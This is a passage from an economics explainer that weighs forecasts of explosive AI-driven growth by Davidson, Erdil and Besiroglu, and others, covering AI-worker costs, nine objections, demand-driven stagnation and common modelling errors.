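This is the condition from Aghion, Jones and Jones in another form. With λ/β at 0.32, α has to exceed 0.68. If that ratio describes technology that multiplies labor alone, it converts to about 2/9 and the threshold rises to 0.78. To reverse the result, inputs that nobody can accumulate would have to earn more than 32 percent of income in the first case, or 22 percent in the second. Natural resources earn under 5 percent, so the most likely candidate is human work. The argument therefore depends on AI doing nearly all the work that humans do.

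Their second argument does not rely on technical progress or increasing returns. In the model where firms buy AI workers, growth exceeds 30 percent if an AI worker's price is below $150,000 · s^(10/7), where s is the saving rate. At a saving rate of 20 percent, the limit is $15,000, which is also their estimate of the price.

That price is the crucial number, because it determines how much output the economy gets from each unit of capital. Here is their model with the 25 percent saving and 5 percent depreciation of the earlier example:

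| Assumption | Output per unit of capital | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| AI worker costs $15,000 | 1.5 | 33% |
| AI workers wear out by 30% a year | 1.5 | 15% |
| Each AI worker also needs a $100,000 robot | 0.36 | 4% |
| Matching a brain takes ten times the computation | 0.30 | 2.5% |

Any one of the last three changes would bring growth below 30 percent, and none is far-fetched. The $15,000 estimate assumes that a chip runs for three years, which seems inconsistent with the near-zero depreciation in the calculation. Erdil and Besiroglu acknowledge that if all capital wore out by about 30 percent a year, the required saving rate would double to 40 percent. They also note that they omit the cost of robots and that heavy demand could raise the price of computing.

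But they also cite hardware prices that halve every 2.5 years. At that pace, a tenfold underestimate of the computation needed would mean a delay of only about eight years. The argument is therefore weak as a claim about today's prices but stronger as a claim about the 2030s or 2040s, provided robots get cheaper too.

The third argument concerns a jump in output rather than a lasting change in growth. Suppose a tenth of tasks still need people, σ is 0.5, and AI makes the other tasks essentially free. If people and other inputs can all move to the remaining tasks, output rises 100-fold, enough for 30 percent annual growth for more than 17 years. This result depends on the assumption that the automated tasks are essentially free. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that all the world's computing hardware could run at most 100 million simulated workers, far fewer than the number of human workers. If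 AI adds only nine times the existing input, output can rise at most tenfold, even under full automation.

### Objections that do and do not reverse the result

The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023) criticizes both forecasts. It calls explosive growth a trivial consequence of the AK model, where growth lasts only if the exponent on capital is exactly one. That criticism is fair for a model without research, but when machines also do research, the result only requires an exponent above 0.68 or 0.78, not exactly one.

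Another prediction in the critique is that the returns to research will fall toward zero. In the combined economy above, cutting them from 1/3 to 1/10 delayed infinite output from about year 70 to year 170. With a 5 percent share for natural resources, the returns would have to fall below 0.05 to prevent infinite output. A century's delay would still matter a great deal to a forecast for 2100.

A better objection is that research may be spread over a growing number of products. An idea for making pizza does not necessarily help anyone make hamburgers. If the number of products grows as fast as research does, each product gets no more research than before, and technology keeps growing at a steady rate. As in the earlier case, growth then needs about 370 years to reach 30 percent. Davidson examined a model of this kind by the economist Pietro Peretto, in which new firms absorb the increasing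 returns. Davidson found it implausible because the number of firms would have to grow faster than the population, and because output would become infinite if a government banned new firms. Still, the model made Davidson think steady growth slightly more likely.

Erdil and Besiroglu consider nine objections and estimate how likely each is to prevent explosive growth:

| Objection | Chance that it prevents explosive growth |
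|---|---|
| Governments restrict AI | 10–33% |
| Land, energy or other inputs run short | 10–33% |
| Automation is slow | 10–33% |
| AI is too hard to align with what its users want | 10–33% |
| Official statistics miss the growth | 10–33% |
| Research is harder than expected | 1–10% |
| People prefer goods and services made by people | 1–10% |
| Earlier technologies did not speed up growth | 1–10% |
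| Physical limits bind | 1–10% |

On regulation, Erdil and Besiroglu expect AI to resemble nuclear weapons more than nuclear power, because countries that hold back would lose wealth and military strength. They note that Britain banned the export of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers during the Industrial Revolution, and that smugglers defeated the bans. But stopping machines at a border is different from regulating chips that a few companies make, and they concede that the large amount of hardware AI needs makes it easier to control.

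Their reply on slow automation has a weakness. They argue that the gap between AI's first large effects and full automation could hardly exceed 30 to 40 years. But a 10,000-fold rise in output averages at least 30 percent growth a year only if it takes 35 years or less, so a 40-year gap falls just short. Growth could still pass 30 percent near the end, because the last tasks to be automated are the worst bottlenecks.

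Their reply on human preferences is more convincing, at least for a few years of fast growth. If people insist on human work for a quarter of what they buy, and σ is 1/3, output can still rise eightfold, which is enough for eight years of 30 percent growth.

### How confident are the forecasters?

Erdil and Besiroglu conclude that explosive growth this century is "about as likely as not", which they define as 33 to 66 percent, if AI that can do most or all human tasks arrives this century. They consider anything under 20 percent unreasonably low. Davidson puts the probability at more than 10 percent.

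These numbers are closer than they appear. Davidson's includes the chance that the AI never arrives. It multiplies a probability of more than 30 percent that sufficiently advanced AI is developed in time by one of more than a third that explosive growth follows. If Erdil and Besiroglu's figure is 50 percent and the AI itself has a 30 percent chance, their forecast becomes 15 percent. (Their introduction gives even odds for automation and explosive growth together, but their conclusion makes the odds conditional on the AI.)

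Erdil and Besiroglu's confidence also depends on how the nine objections are related. If the objections were independent, the chance that none of them holds would be between 9 and 57 percent, or 24 percent if each objection is given the midpoint of its range. They argue that the objections tend to succeed or fail together. For example, if AI turns out to be very good at solving problems, it will help with both shortages and slow research. That is plausible, but much of the increase from 24 percent to about even odds depends on it.

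Economists have been far more skeptical. In a survey that Davidson cites, every expert thought it 90 percent likely that growth in income per person would average less than 5 percent a year through 2100. But the survey did not ask about extreme outcomes or mention AI, so the experts may have assumed that nothing like it would arrive.

Davidson replies to the objection that 30 percent growth is unprecedented by noting that 0.3 percent growth was unprecedented in 1400, as was 3 percent in 1900. This shows that the highest growth rate so far is a poor upper limit on future growth, but it gives no reason to expect another tenfold increase. The argument for that increase still depends on the assumption that AI can replace people.

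### Stagnation from weak demand

Every forecast so far assumes that firms can sell whatever they can produce. *Artificial Intelligence, Jobs, Inequality and Productivity* (Gries and Naudé, 2018) drops that assumption by adding limits on demand to a standard growth model. *Artificial Intelligence, Income Distribution and Economic Growth* (Gries and Naudé, 2020) also drops the representative household, a single household that stands for everyone. Such a household both works and owns the machines, so it gains in profits what it loses in wages. *The Race of Man and Machine* (Gries and Naudé, 2021) replaces it with two groups of households. In Almeida and colleagues' summary of the result, growth stagnates if automation makes incomes unequal enough for weak demand to limit production.

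A much simpler calculation than theirs shows how this can happen. Suppose workers spend everything they earn and owners save 75 percent of their income. With a capital share of 1/3, total saving is 25 percent of output, as in the worked example. If AI raises the capital share to 1/2, desired saving rises to 37.5 percent of output.

If firms invest all of that saving, growth in the substitutable-capital case doubles from 5 to 10 percent. But suppose output was 100 and firms keep investing 25 because they see no customers for more. Output then has to fall to 67, the level at which owners save only 25. The same shift in income either doubles growth or cuts output by a third, depending on whether investment rises with saving.

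That is the assumption to change. A tax on owners that pays for transfers to workers would restore demand, and so would more public investment or interest rates low enough to make firms invest. (In the overlapping-generations models, by contrast, growth stops because too little of the economy's income is saved.)

The Foundation for American Innovation argues that such shortfalls are temporary, because governments and central banks can manage total demand. This is a serious objection to forecasts of long-run stagnation, but it is less convincing for the first years of a rapid change, when policy may react late. For now, investment is not a source of weak demand, given the boom in AI data centers.

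### Common errors

A ten-year forecast and a long-run limit describe different periods, so they don't necessarily conflict. On the hyperbolic path that starts at 2 percent growth and becomes infinite in year 50, output after ten years is only 2.3 percent higher than under steady 2 percent growth. Aghion and Bunel's central forecast is a gain of 6.8 percent over a decade, about three times as large, so the "modest" forecast is the more optimistic one for the first ten years. Gains by 2034, whether small or large, would not show whether growth will become explosive by 2100.

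Another error is to count AI workers twice. In the small economy with 800 machines and 100 workers, firms could convert a third of their capital into 33 AI workers, which raised output from 200 to 212. A modeler who adds the AI workers but forgets to subtract the converted capital gets 242, a gain of 21 percent instead of 6 percent. The same error would occur in the first table if the combined case included both machines that can replace people and a separate stock of AI workers, because they are the same machines.

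A modeler can make a similar mistake with software by counting one improvement in both N and A. If a better program lets the same chips do the work of twice as many AI workers, the improvement belongs in N. It should raise A as well only if those workers discover something or if the program makes other production more efficient.

Readers can also take a date of infinite output too literally. Davidson discusses a curve, fitted to 12,000 years of world output, that reaches infinity in 2047, but doesn't treat this as a forecast because the curve assumes that more output still leads to more people.

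Some limit will stop any such path, and it may do so before growth becomes explosive. In the combined economy, growth reaches 30 percent around year 58, twelve years before output becomes infinite. Output has grown more than 400-fold by year 58. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that land and energy leave room for at least a 100-fold increase without better efficiency. If the limit were 100-fold, the economy would reach it around year 51, with growth at about 19 percent, and would never meet the 30 percent definition of explosive growth.

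The outcome changes if automation multiplies research tenfold on the first day. Growth then reaches 30 percent around year 25, when output is about 45 times its starting level and still well below the limit.
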